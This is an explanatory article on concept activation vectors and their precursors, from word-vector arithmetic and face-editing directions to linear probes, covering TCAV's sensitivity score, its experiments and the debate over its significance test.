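# Concept activation vectors and the later reading and steering directions in language models

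## Concepts as directions in neural networks before 2017

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that stands for a concept a person has chosen, such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and a way to measure how much a concept matters to a network's decisions. Since 2022 researchers have looked for similar directions in language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They use some of these directions to detect a concept (reading vectors) and others to change what a model writes (steering vectors).

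The idea that a concept can correspond to a direction is older than the terms "concept activation vector", "reading direction" and "steering direction". Between 2013 and 2016, several groups working on words, computer-generated faces and image classifiers found and used such directions. Their methods already included most of the arithmetic in the later work.

### Reading, adding and erasing

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and outputs a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last blocks output 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions in the image, so the activation at that depth is a vector of 100,352 numbers. Each image becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space is another vector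 with the same number of entries.

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are (4, 6) and (6, 4) for two photographs of smiling faces and (1, 2) and (3, 0) for two of unsmiling faces. The smiling faces average (5, 5) and the others (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference of means, (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8).

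*Reading* means projecting an activation onto v by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The unsmiling average scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the smiling average scores 7. A new photograph that scores 6 probably shows a smile.

*Steering* means adding a multiple of v to an activation. Adding 5v, which is (3, 4), to the unsmiling average of (2, 1) gives (5, 5). This raises the score from 2 to 7 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged. In a real network, the later layers would then compute from the altered activation.

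*Erasing* means multiplying v by an activation's score and subtracting the result from the activation. The unsmiling average becomes (2, 1) − 2v = (0.8, −0.6), and the smiling average becomes (5, 5) − 7v = (0.8, −0.6). Both averages now score zero, and because they are identical, they no longer distinguish the two groups.

This method returns a vector even when the grouping is meaningless. If the photographs are sorted by coin toss, subtracting the two averages still gives a vector that looks as plausible as the smile direction. One safeguard is a random-direction control, which repeats the experiment with a meaningless direction in place of the learned one to see whether the result goes away. Early work varies a good deal in how far it guarded against meaningless directions.

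### Arithmetic on words

The best-known early example comes from word embeddings. An embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary its own vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, which a small network learns while it is trained to predict words from their neighbours. (The vector is also the activation of that network's first layer when the word is the input, so the vocabulary above carries over.)

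Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that a given relationship between words tends to appear as the same offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result very close to "queen". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tested this with 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family relations) and 10,675 about grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", the program computes biggest − big + small and looks up the nearest word, which must match the correct answer exactly. Their skip-gram model answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly, compared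 with 9% and 36% for an older recurrent network trained on the same text.

The direction here comes from a single pair of words, and the operation is addition. Cognitive scientists had already proposed that analogies work like parallelograms, as Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) point out in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*.

The test had no baseline, though, and its results depended heavily on excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed those words as answers and found that in 93% of cases the nearest word was the one the offset had been added to, so "king" plus the offset typically lands nearest to "king". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) found that allowing them reduced accuracy on the full test set from 74% to 21%.

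Linzen also tried leaving out the offset and returning the word closest to the third word in the question. This scored 70% on plurals, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Going in the *opposite* direction from the offset still scored 45%. That is very nearly a random-direction control, and it undermines the plural score as evidence for a plural direction. Across all categories, however, the standard method scored 60% in one of the embeddings he tested, 36 points better than ignoring the offset. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, replaced the test with measures of the offsets themselves and concluded that several popular embeddings do encode such regularities. The directions seem to be real, but the headline accuracies overstated how much they contributed to the correct answers.

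### A gender direction, and its removal

The two words in a gendered pair can differ in ways unrelated to gender. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. They took the difference within each pair and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. One axis accounted for most of the variation, which they called the gender direction, g.

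They also compared the result with chance by running the same analysis on ten random vectors in the same 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws. With random vectors, no single axis stood out, and the variation declined gradually from one axis to the next. This is a simple null distribution, meaning the results to expect if the effect is absent, and the comparison is good evidence that the ten differences share something.

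Bolukbasi and colleagues then used directions both to measure gender associations and to remove them. They projected the names of occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. The scores correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is (rank correlation 0.51). To remove the gender component from words that ought to be neutral, they replaced each word vector w with w − (w·g)g, where g is the gender direction, and rescaled the result to length one. They kept the gender component of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother".

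Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the gender direction was erased, and 6% afterwards. The embedding's completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The score on a standard analogy benchmark stayed at 57.0, so the erasure did little other damage. The comparison covers the original embedding and two debiased versions, but not a version with a random direction erased, which would have separated the effect of removing gender from the effect of removing any direction.

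The analogy in the title "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" has the weakness that Linzen described. The standard lookup excludes words that appear in the question, so it cannot answer "computer programmer" for the woman. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, they got that answer. They still hold that embeddings carry human biases, but they consider analogies the wrong tool for finding them. This objection does not apply to the occupation scores, which do not depend on the lookup rule.

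Bolukbasi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 218 gender-specific words from a dictionary and ran it over three million terms to find other gender-specific words. Their 2016 paper thus contains one direction that came from subtraction and another that came from training a classifier, a method that later work also used.

### Smiles, glasses and moustaches

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to image generators in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, citing word-vector arithmetic as their inspiration. Their model has an encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers (its latent vector), and a decoder, which turns such a list back into a picture. They trained it on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities without using the photographs' labels, such as "eyeglasses" or "bangs".

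"Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric" describes a generative model of faces trained without attribute labels. Larsen and colleagues used the labels only afterwards. For each attribute, they averaged the latent vectors of the faces that had it and subtracted the average for the faces that did not. Adding the resulting "visual attribute vector" to a new face's latent vector and decoding the sum gave the same face with glasses or a fringe. They judged the results by eye. They warned that the method would struggle with attributes that go together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and their own images show a strong link between being a man and having a moustache. They also noted that Radford and colleagues had already found directions for smiles and eyeglasses in a different kind of generator, which had no encoder and so could not edit an existing photograph.

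*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) reports an example of the correlation problem. White's online service added or removed smiles in people's photographs, and users could see that removing a smile also made the face more masculine. In the dataset, men made up about 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones, so the difference between the average smiling face and the average unsmiling face included gender as well as smiling. White eliminated the side effect by repeating images until men and women were balanced in both groups.

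White's second fix dealt with a flaw in the "blurry" label. Moving away from that label sharpened faces but also brightened them, apparently because the labelers tended to call dark pictures blurry. White stopped using the labels. Instead, he blurred each photograph in a set with a filter and subtracted the average of the originals from the average of the blurred copies. The two groups now differed only in blur, and the brightening went away. Two inputs that are alike except for the property of interest make a contrast pair, and steering work on language models later relied heavily on such pairs.

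White also used these vectors for reading. Projecting a face's latent vector onto an attribute vector gives a score, and a cutoff on the score makes a classifier. Averaged over 40 attributes, the classifiers were 86% accurate for one generator and 84% for another, compared with 87% for the best purpose-built system he lists. These averages overstate how well the method works, since a classifier can do very well on a rare attribute by always answering no. Smiling is a fairer test because about half the faces show it, so guessing would be right about half the time. One generator reached 87% on smiling, but the other reached only 68%. White proposed using these accuracies to compare attribute vectors. They are also a partial check that a vector represents the attribute it is named after, because a vector computed from randomly assigned labels would score near chance on a balanced attribute.

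### Editing through a classifier

All the face editors so far worked in the latent space of a model built to generate pictures. In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) instead used VGG-19, a network trained only to name the object in a photograph, without any further training. They argued that a classifier's final step separates classes with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers must arrange images so that flat boundaries work. If a flat boundary separates bearded faces from beardless ones, a straight line should lead from one side to the other.

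To add a beard, the method goes as follows:

1. Pick the 100 bearded and the 100 beardless faces most similar to the photograph in question, run them through VGG-19, and record the activations at three of its layers.
2. Subtract the mean activation of the beardless faces from that of the bearded ones. Call the difference w.
3. Run the photograph itself through the network and add a multiple of w to its activation.
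4. Search for an image whose activations match the altered ones, by starting from some image and adjusting its pixels step by step, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring pixels similar.

The last step is necessary because a classifier has no decoder.

Upchurch and colleagues evaluated their method more carefully than Larsen and colleagues had evaluated theirs. They used both methods to make six changes to 38 test faces, and 136 crowd workers picked the picture that best showed the attribute while keeping the person recognisable. The workers preferred Upchurch's simpler method by 12 to 1 overall, with ratios ranging from about 5 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses. A meaningless direction would be very unlikely to do so well, but Upchurch and colleagues report no test with a random direction of the same size. The comparison therefore does not show how much of each edit any push on the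 activations would produce, though for something as specific as a pair of glasses the answer is presumably very little.

They acknowledged that the method can fail. If the bearded faces are also older, adding w makes the subject look older too. If the two groups are too varied, the average may not correspond to any possible face, and one of their examples has a nose with two tips. Moving too far along w also makes the picture look unnatural. A straight line is guaranteed to cross a flat boundary, but the points on the other side may still be far from any real photograph.

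Deep feature interpolation, introduced by Upchurch and colleagues, is the closest precursor of later steering in its mechanics. It computes a difference of means from the activations of a network trained for some other purpose and adds it to the activation of a new input. The method then converts the altered activation back into pixels, rather than running the rest of the network on it to see how the output would change.

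### Thermometers

The last of the early methods leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied what information each layer of a network makes available. They froze the network and trained a separate linear classifier to predict the right answer from one layer's activations alone. The classifier computes Wh + b, where h is the activation, to get one score per possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio called such a classifier a probe and compared it to a thermometer, which measures the temperature at one spot without changing it.

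In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a linear classifier, or probe, trained on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily with depth to 31% after the last. Nobody had trained the middle layers to make the categories linearly separable. Alain and Bengio attributed the improvement to the pressure on the final layer, which training passes back to the earlier ones. They also used probes on a deliberately overlong network with a shortcut around its first half, and showed that training had left that half unused.

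A probe for a two-way question, such as "smile or no smile?", has a single weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. A CAV is a vector of this kind. Probes are still routinely used on language models. *LPASS* (2025), a study on detecting security flaws in computer code, describes them as classifiers attached after each layer.

Alain and Bengio recognised that a probe, a classifier trained on a layer's activations, may find a pattern in anything when the layer has hundreds of thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues had just shown that large networks can memorise randomly assigned labels, and Alain and Bengio wrote that a probe that did the same would give "entirely meaningless" readings. In one experiment they therefore let each probe see only 1,000 randomly chosen activations from its layer. They did not train a probe on shuffled labels and report how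 well it did, which would have measured this risk.

"Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes" (2016) reports that, on a set of handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had an 8% error rate, while a probe on the layers of an untrained, randomly initialised network had a 2% error rate. A low error therefore does not show that training put the information there. A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information, because it only reads the activations and does not change them.

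### Two strands

By the end of 2016, researchers were using directions in two ways. Some read them by training a probe on activations or projecting onto a vector, then reported what the layer contained. Others moved along them to add an offset to a word, a smile to a face, or a beard to a photograph. Bolukbasi and colleagues and White each did both with closely related vectors. Still, the two uses had different standards of evidence. Researchers who read directions worried about overfitting and measured accuracy on held-out examples. Those who edited faces mostly looked at the output, and noticed that a direction contained something extra when the picture looked wrong.

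Kim and colleagues credit Alain and Bengio, among others, with showing that a simple linear classifier can learn a meaningful direction. In the same passage, they mention Mikolov's word vectors and two 2017 papers on generative models, but not the work of Larsen, White or Upchurch.

It is hard to judge from the methods of the later language-model work where its ideas came from. A researcher who in 2023 subtracted two mean activations and added the result to a model's activations as it ran could have got the idea from Kim and colleagues, from work on editing images of faces, from word arithmetic, or from more than one of them. The subtraction doesn't identify the source, because Upchurch and colleagues had done it to a classifier's activations before Kim and colleagues named the concept activation vector. Better evidence would be a citation, or the use of something Kim and colleagues added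 to the older methods, such as measuring the rate at which a network's output changes along a direction or statistically testing whether the direction is meaningful.

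## How TCAV learns a concept direction and measures its effect (2017–2018)

Alain and Bengio's probes could detect that a layer held information about stripes, but not whether later layers used it. Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to test this. The method takes a trained classifier, one of its classes and a concept the user chooses, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how consistently the class score responds to the concept. Their running example is how much stripes matter when a network labels a photograph "zebra". The paper first appeared in November 2017, and Kim and colleagues presented the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018.

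The main alternative was the saliency map, which marks each pixel of a picture by how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes. Each map covers a single picture, so someone who wants to know how a model recognizes zebras in general has to look through many maps. They also cannot test a concept of their own, because the map only measures the effects of pixels. TCAV instead measures how fast the class score changes as the model's activations move in a concept direction.

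### From example pictures to a direction

The user defines a concept by supplying pictures of it:

1. Collect a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. Neither has to come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of its classes.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network as far as that layer, and record the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
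4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side, and scale it to length one. This is the CAV.

Suppose the layer has two units with activations a and b, and the trained classifier labels an input "striped" when 3a + 4b is more than 20. The boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 20, and the vector (3, 4) is at right angles to it. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV v = (0.6, 0.8). The rest of the method uses only this direction, not the threshold of 20.

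Up to this point the method is a probe for a yes-or-no question. Some later work drops the classifier. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept-based saliency maps, collects positive and negative examples as Kim and colleagues did, but uses the difference of means as the CAV.

A CAV depends on the random pictures as well as the striped ones, because the classifier uses whatever separates the two sets. If the striped set contains many animals and the random set few, the "striped" direction will be partly an animal direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV against many random sets, typically 500, and keep a result only if the scores pass a significance test for consistency.

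### From a direction to a score

Write f(x) for the activation that picture x produces at the chosen layer, and h for everything the network computes after that layer to reach the score for one class. The score here is the logit, the raw number for a class before the network converts all its scores into probabilities. The gradient of h, written ∇h, has one entry per activation, and each entry is the rate at which the class score rises as that activation rises. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of picture x as

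S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The dot stands for the reading operation from the face and word examples, applied here to a gradient instead of an activation.

Projecting the activation onto v measures how strongly the picture shows stripes at that layer, while projecting the gradient onto v measures how fast the zebra score would rise if the picture showed them slightly more strongly. A picture can score high on the first measure even when stronger stripes would not raise its zebra score.

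In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li explains the sign of the sensitivity using the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The gradient points in the direction that raises the class score fastest, so the sensitivity is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater.

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its pictures with a positive sensitivity:

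TCAV score = (number of pictures in the class with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of pictures in the class)

With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), four photographs of zebras might come out as follows.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

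Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A score of 0.75 means that moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for three quarters of the zebras. It does not mean that stripes account for three quarters of the network's decision, or even that they matter much, because the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Photograph B counts as much as photograph A, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. If three sensitivities were 0.01 and the fourth were −5, the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead, but counting signs keeps the result between 0 and 1 for every layer and class.

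The score also depends on the rest of the network, h. If h is linear, its gradient is the same for every picture, so every sensitivity has the same sign and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1 for any direction. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) observed this tendency in a related score, which became more extreme in layers closer to the output. A score of 1 at a late layer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

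### The derivative as a very small push

The formula above is the short form of a definition that Kim and colleagues give as a limit:

S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] ÷ ε

Conceptual sensitivity can be understood as a steering experiment. The experiment adds the CAV, multiplied by ε, to the activation f(x) and runs the rest of the network. Subtracting the original score from the new one and dividing by ε gives the change in score per unit of ε. Conceptual sensitivity is the limit of this ratio as ε approaches zero, so TCAV and steering measure the same quantity at different values of ε.

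For photograph B, a push of 0.01 along the CAV raises the zebra score by about 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The derivative measures the rate of change only at the starting point, so the rate may differ for larger pushes. Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose one such unit in a later layer switches on once the push exceeds 1, and then lowers the zebra score by 0.6 for each further increase of 1 in the push. A push of 5 then changes the score by 0.2 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4, whereas the initial rate alone would give +1.0. TCAV counts photograph B as positively influenced by stripes, even though a push of 5 lowers its zebra score.

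Moving an activation far along the concept direction can also produce one that no real photograph would. Upchurch and colleagues had the same problem when they moved faces too far along an attribute vector. The derivative is measured at the real activation, so it is a better guide to the effect of small changes in real inputs, but it cannot predict what a large intervention will do.

Pfau and colleagues compared the derivative with a finite push along the CAV in a case where they could measure the concept's effect directly. They trained a classifier on microscope images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that the network would learn to use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how far the prediction moved. They also pushed each image's activation a fixed distance along a contrast CAV and recorded the change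 in the class probability. The two measurements ranked the images in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.85 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The derivative-based sensitivity had a tau of −0.09, no better than chance.

They blame the derivative's assumption that the later layers are linear, but their own figures make it doubtful that this is the main cause. They tried pushes of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and even the smallest ordered 81% of image pairs correctly, compared with 94% for a push of 10 and 45% for TCAV. Between 0.1 and 10, the average change in probability also grew in proportion to the push, as it would if the network were close to linear over that range. A push of 0.1 should then behave much like the derivative, which is defined as the limit when the push shrinks to zero.

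Part of the gap probably comes from how they scored the two methods. They measured the finite push by the change in probability, but scored TCAV by the cosine similarity between the gradient and the CAV. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, so it is a poor measure of which image is more sensitive. TCAV was built to count how many images in a class have a positive derivative along the CAV, so the result is a good reason not to use it to rank single images, but a weaker reason to distrust the derivative itself.

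The released TCAV code, as quoted in a PyTorch forum thread titled *Gradient of activation arrays*, also departs slightly from the formula. The formula takes the gradient of the raw class score and counts positive products, whereas the code takes a gradient that points towards lower class probability and counts negative ones. The reversed sign makes no difference, but using probability instead of the score occasionally could, because a push can raise the zebra score yet lower the zebra probability by raising the horse score more.

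### Comparing two concepts

Related concepts tend to have similar CAVs. For example, a classifier that separates either brown hair or black hair from random pictures will learn mostly "hair". Kim and colleagues address this with the relative CAV, for which the user trains the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random pictures.

Suppose the CAV for brown hair is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for black hair is (0.6, 0.8), and that a class has two pictures with gradients (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The sensitivities to brown hair are 1.34 and 1.32, and those to black hair are 1.32 and 1.34. Both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, so both raise the class score, but the TCAV scores don't show which matters more. If a classifier trained to separate brown hair from black gives the direction (0.71, −0.71), the sensitivities are 0.07 and −0.07 and the relative score is 0.5, so neither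 colour has a consistently larger effect.

With more than two concepts, TCAV contrasts each one with all the others. For example, it learns the relative CAV for stripes by separating striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. Many of the experiments, including those on zebras and eye disease, use relative CAVs.

The drawback of a relative score is that it mixes two effects. Moving along the stripes-against-dots direction means more stripes and also fewer dots, so a high score may mean that stripes make the model more likely to predict the class, that dots make it less likely, or both. An earlier draft of the paper shows a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by a "striped" CAV trained against other textures, the lowest-ranked pictures had checkered or knitted patterns instead of being plain. They attributed these patterns to the textures used as the opposing set.

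### Checking that a CAV fits its name

Before measuring any effect, Kim and colleagues checked whether their directions represented the labeled concepts. In one check, they took pictures that had not been used to train a CAV and sorted them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, and when they sorted neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. In the earlier draft, the corgi photographs closest to "striped" had a striped tube or vertical blinds in the background.

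The draft recommends that users run this check each time to make sure their examples were good enough. The check takes little effort and can expose a bad concept set, but it depends on a person looking at a few pictures and finding a link. It also turns up unintended associations, such as one between pinstripes and CEOs, who tend to be photographed in suits.

Another check starts from a random image and adjusts its pixels to push the activation as far as possible along the CAV. For the knitted, corgi and husky CAVs this gave recognisable wool and dogs. The zebra CAV gave stripes together with textures that suggested water, trees and grass, presumably because zebra photographs usually have them in the background. The classifier's CAV had picked up features correlated with the concept, as White's smile vector did.

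On held-out pictures, the linear classifiers separated simple concepts such as colours with high accuracy at every layer. Their accuracy for objects and people rose with depth, consistent with other researchers' findings that early layers handle edges and textures.

### Zebras, fire engines and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues ran TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Their concepts covered colours, textures, objects, gender and race. They took the texture images from an existing labelled collection and generated 500 pictures for colour by filling in the colour channels at random.

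Many results matched common sense. Red mattered to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others exposed associations in the training photographs, such as the "female" concept being relevant to aprons, although the networks were never given gender labels. For zebras, the dotted concept also scored highly at one layer of GoogLeNet, but it failed the significance test, and stripes always scored highest among the CAVs that passed.

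Li reports a similar run from the released code on Inception V3, with 50 pictures in each set. Stripes and zigzags passed the test, and dots failed. It is unknown whether the network uses zigzags to recognise zebras, as Pfau and colleagues point out about the same concept in GoogLeNet. The zigzag direction may just overlap with the striped one, and nobody had an independent way to check. All the ImageNet results have this weakness, so they are convincing mainly where they agree with what people already believed.

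The dumbbell experiment shows that 30 pictures can be enough to learn a CAV. Earlier work at Google had generated images that maximised a network's "dumbbell" score, and the dumbbells in them had arms attached. ImageNet has no label for arms, so Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each concept from an image search engine. Arms had higher TCAV scores for the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. With so few pictures and many thousands of activations in a layer, a classifier could separate the concept pictures from random ones by chance, so repeated retraining against random sets matters more here than anywhere else in the paper.

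### Captions with an approximate ground truth

Because they had no ground truth for what an ordinary network relied on, Kim and colleagues built a task in which they could work it out. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. With no noise, the caption always named the right class, so a picture of a cab had "cab" written at the bottom. With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks, each on data with a different noise level. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

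They then tested each network on pictures with no captions. A network that had relied on the picture should still do well, and one that had relied on the caption should do badly. They used this accuracy as the approximate ground truth for which one the network had relied on. For TCAV, they made an "image" CAV from each class's photographs and a "caption" CAV from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

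The TCAV scores tracked the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption, even the one trained with captions that were always right, and the image concept scored high in all of them. For cucumbers, the networks differed, and those with higher image concept scores were also more accurate without captions.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the score measures something about how a network decides, because the accuracy was measured in a separate experiment. The test is still small, with four networks and two very different concepts. Removing a caption changes the input a lot, while TCAV predicts the effect of a tiny change inside the network. The two results could therefore have disagreed, which is partly why their agreement is encouraging.

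Kim and colleagues also used these networks to study saliency maps. They recruited fifty people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them two kinds of map. The maps came from the networks with no noise and with 100% noise, and each participant saw maps from only one network. Each participant did six tasks, one for each combination of object class and kind of map. In each task, participants saw four pictures with their maps, then rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption each were to the network. They also rated their own confidence.

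The participants identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The two kinds of map never both led people to the correct answer.

So these saliency maps did not tell people whether a network was reading the caption. The study is less useful for comparing the maps with TCAV, because no participant saw a TCAV score. A fairer trial would have shown one group the maps and another group a chart of TCAV scores for the same networks. People would very likely have done better with the chart, since the scores directly measure the caption's effect, but they could also have misread it, for instance by taking a score as the share of the decision due to the caption.

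### A doctor's view of an eye-disease model

The last experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. The grades run from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels (microaneurysms) or scars from laser treatment, and different signs are typical of different grades. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and went over the results with a medical expert.

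At grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with the grade had high scores and unrelated signs had low ones. At grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high score. The network also tended to misgrade mild cases as moderate, as one would expect if it responded to that sign too readily. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysm less weight at grade 1.

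Here TCAV gave a plausible explanation of a known error in terms an expert could use. The evidence comes from one model and one doctor, and the explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody tested whether reducing the network's response to the aneurysm sign would stop the misgrading. An obvious test would have been to subtract a multiple of the aneurysm CAV from the activations.

### The push in the draft

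As published, TCAV computes a derivative at each activation without changing the activation. Kim and colleagues nonetheless classify it as a "global perturbation method" that perturbs data points towards a concept, a description that fits their equation only if the perturbation is infinitely small.

In an earlier draft of the TCAV paper, the researchers added the CAV to a picture's activation, ran the rest of the network, and counted the share of a class's pictures whose class probability went up. They reported this for eight classes. Adding "yellow" raised the probability of "cab" more consistently than adding any other colour did. Adding "baby" raised the probability of "school bus", apparently because some of the photographs showed children in or near the bus. Adding "red" raised the probability of "cucumber", which the researchers attributed to tomatoes and other red vegetables in the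 same pictures. Subtracting the CAV had the opposite effect. Random directions also changed the probabilities, but much less consistently.

The draft also proposes using CAVs "to adjust the results of a network during inference time". It suggests that adding a multiple of a CAV to an intermediate layer could strengthen or weaken a concept, and might reduce a bias that the network had picked up in training. Later work on steering language models uses the same method, adding a scalar multiple of a direction at a middle layer. However, the draft used the method only to measure how much a concept mattered, and did not try to correct a network's behaviour with it. The conference paper explains how to compute the direction and the derivative along it, but does not describe adding a larger multiple of the CAV.

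Every network that Kim and colleagues tested, in both the draft and the final version, took images as input. The equations don't require images, only a layer of activations and a score with a gradient. The code that Kim and colleagues released later included an example on KDD99, a dataset of computer network connection records, and *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the Captum toolbox, applies the method to text. Li still describes TCAV's use on text and tables as relatively limited. The method fits a text classifier directly because the classifier has a fixed set of classes. But a model that writes text has no single class whose inputs one could count, so to use TCAV on it, one would first have to choose an output to differentiate.

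## TCAV's significance test and the objections to it

A linear classifier, like a difference of means, gives a direction even when the photographs are sorted at random. If a user labels fifty random photographs "striped" and trains a classifier to tell them from fifty others, the result is still a CAV, which can be used to compute a TCAV score for zebras. Kim and colleagues call this "potential for learning a meaningless CAV" a pitfall of their method, and they added a significance test to guard against it.

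### How the test works

Their reasoning is that a meaningful concept should give similar scores each time the CAV is retrained. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Keep the concept pictures fixed and draw many sets of random pictures, typically 500.
2. Train one CAV against each random set and compute its TCAV score for the class.
3. Run a two-sided t-test on the scores, with a mean of 0.5 as the null hypothesis. A score of 0.5 means that the concept pushes the class score up for half of the pictures and down for the rest.
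4. Apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, m. Kim and colleagues set m = 2, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.
5. Report the concept only if the p-value is below the corrected threshold.

Because the test is two-sided, a concept can also pass with a mean score well below 0.5, which indicates that the concept counts against the class.

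Kim and colleagues describe only one rejection, of the "dotted" concept for zebras, which had high scores at mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet. Their chart of results omits rejected CAVs and shows an asterisk instead. The rejection looks right, but it's weak evidence for the test, because dots were already known to have little to do with zebras and one correct rejection gives no estimate of how many meaningless CAVs pass the test.

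The correction for multiple tests is also weak. For zebras in GoogLeNet alone, three textures at nine layers make 27 tests. If none of the textures had an effect and the test worked as intended, a threshold of 0.025 would give 0.7 false positives on average. Dividing 0.05 by 27 instead of 2 would lower the threshold to about 0.002.

### The effect of the number of runs

The t-statistic is the distance between the mean score and 0.5, divided by the standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. Suppose the mean score is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.15:

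| Runs | Standard error | t | Smallest t that passes at 0.025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 2.5 | 2.7 | fails |
| 500 | 0.0067 | 17.9 | 2.2 | passes |

Without the correction, t would need to exceed only 2.3, and the ten runs would have passed. With 500 runs, the correction makes no practical difference, and a mean score of 0.516 would pass if the spread were the same. A concept that passes after 500 runs therefore has an average score that differs from 0.5, possibly by very little.

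### Comparing with 0.5 or with random concepts

The published paper gives 0.5 as the null, but later users have often compared a concept with random pictures instead. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe this as the original test. They train 30 CAVs for each concept and a group of "random CAVs", each of which separates one random set from another. They then use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, and require p < 0.01. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, train against 70 random sets and also compare with random pictures. Their score is the average sensitivity instead of the share of sensitivities that are positive, so its neutral value is 0, not 0.5.

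With the usual score, random CAVs should average 0.5. Swapping the two sets of pictures reverses the CAV, which flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Nicolson and colleagues find that the average is often very close to 0.5.

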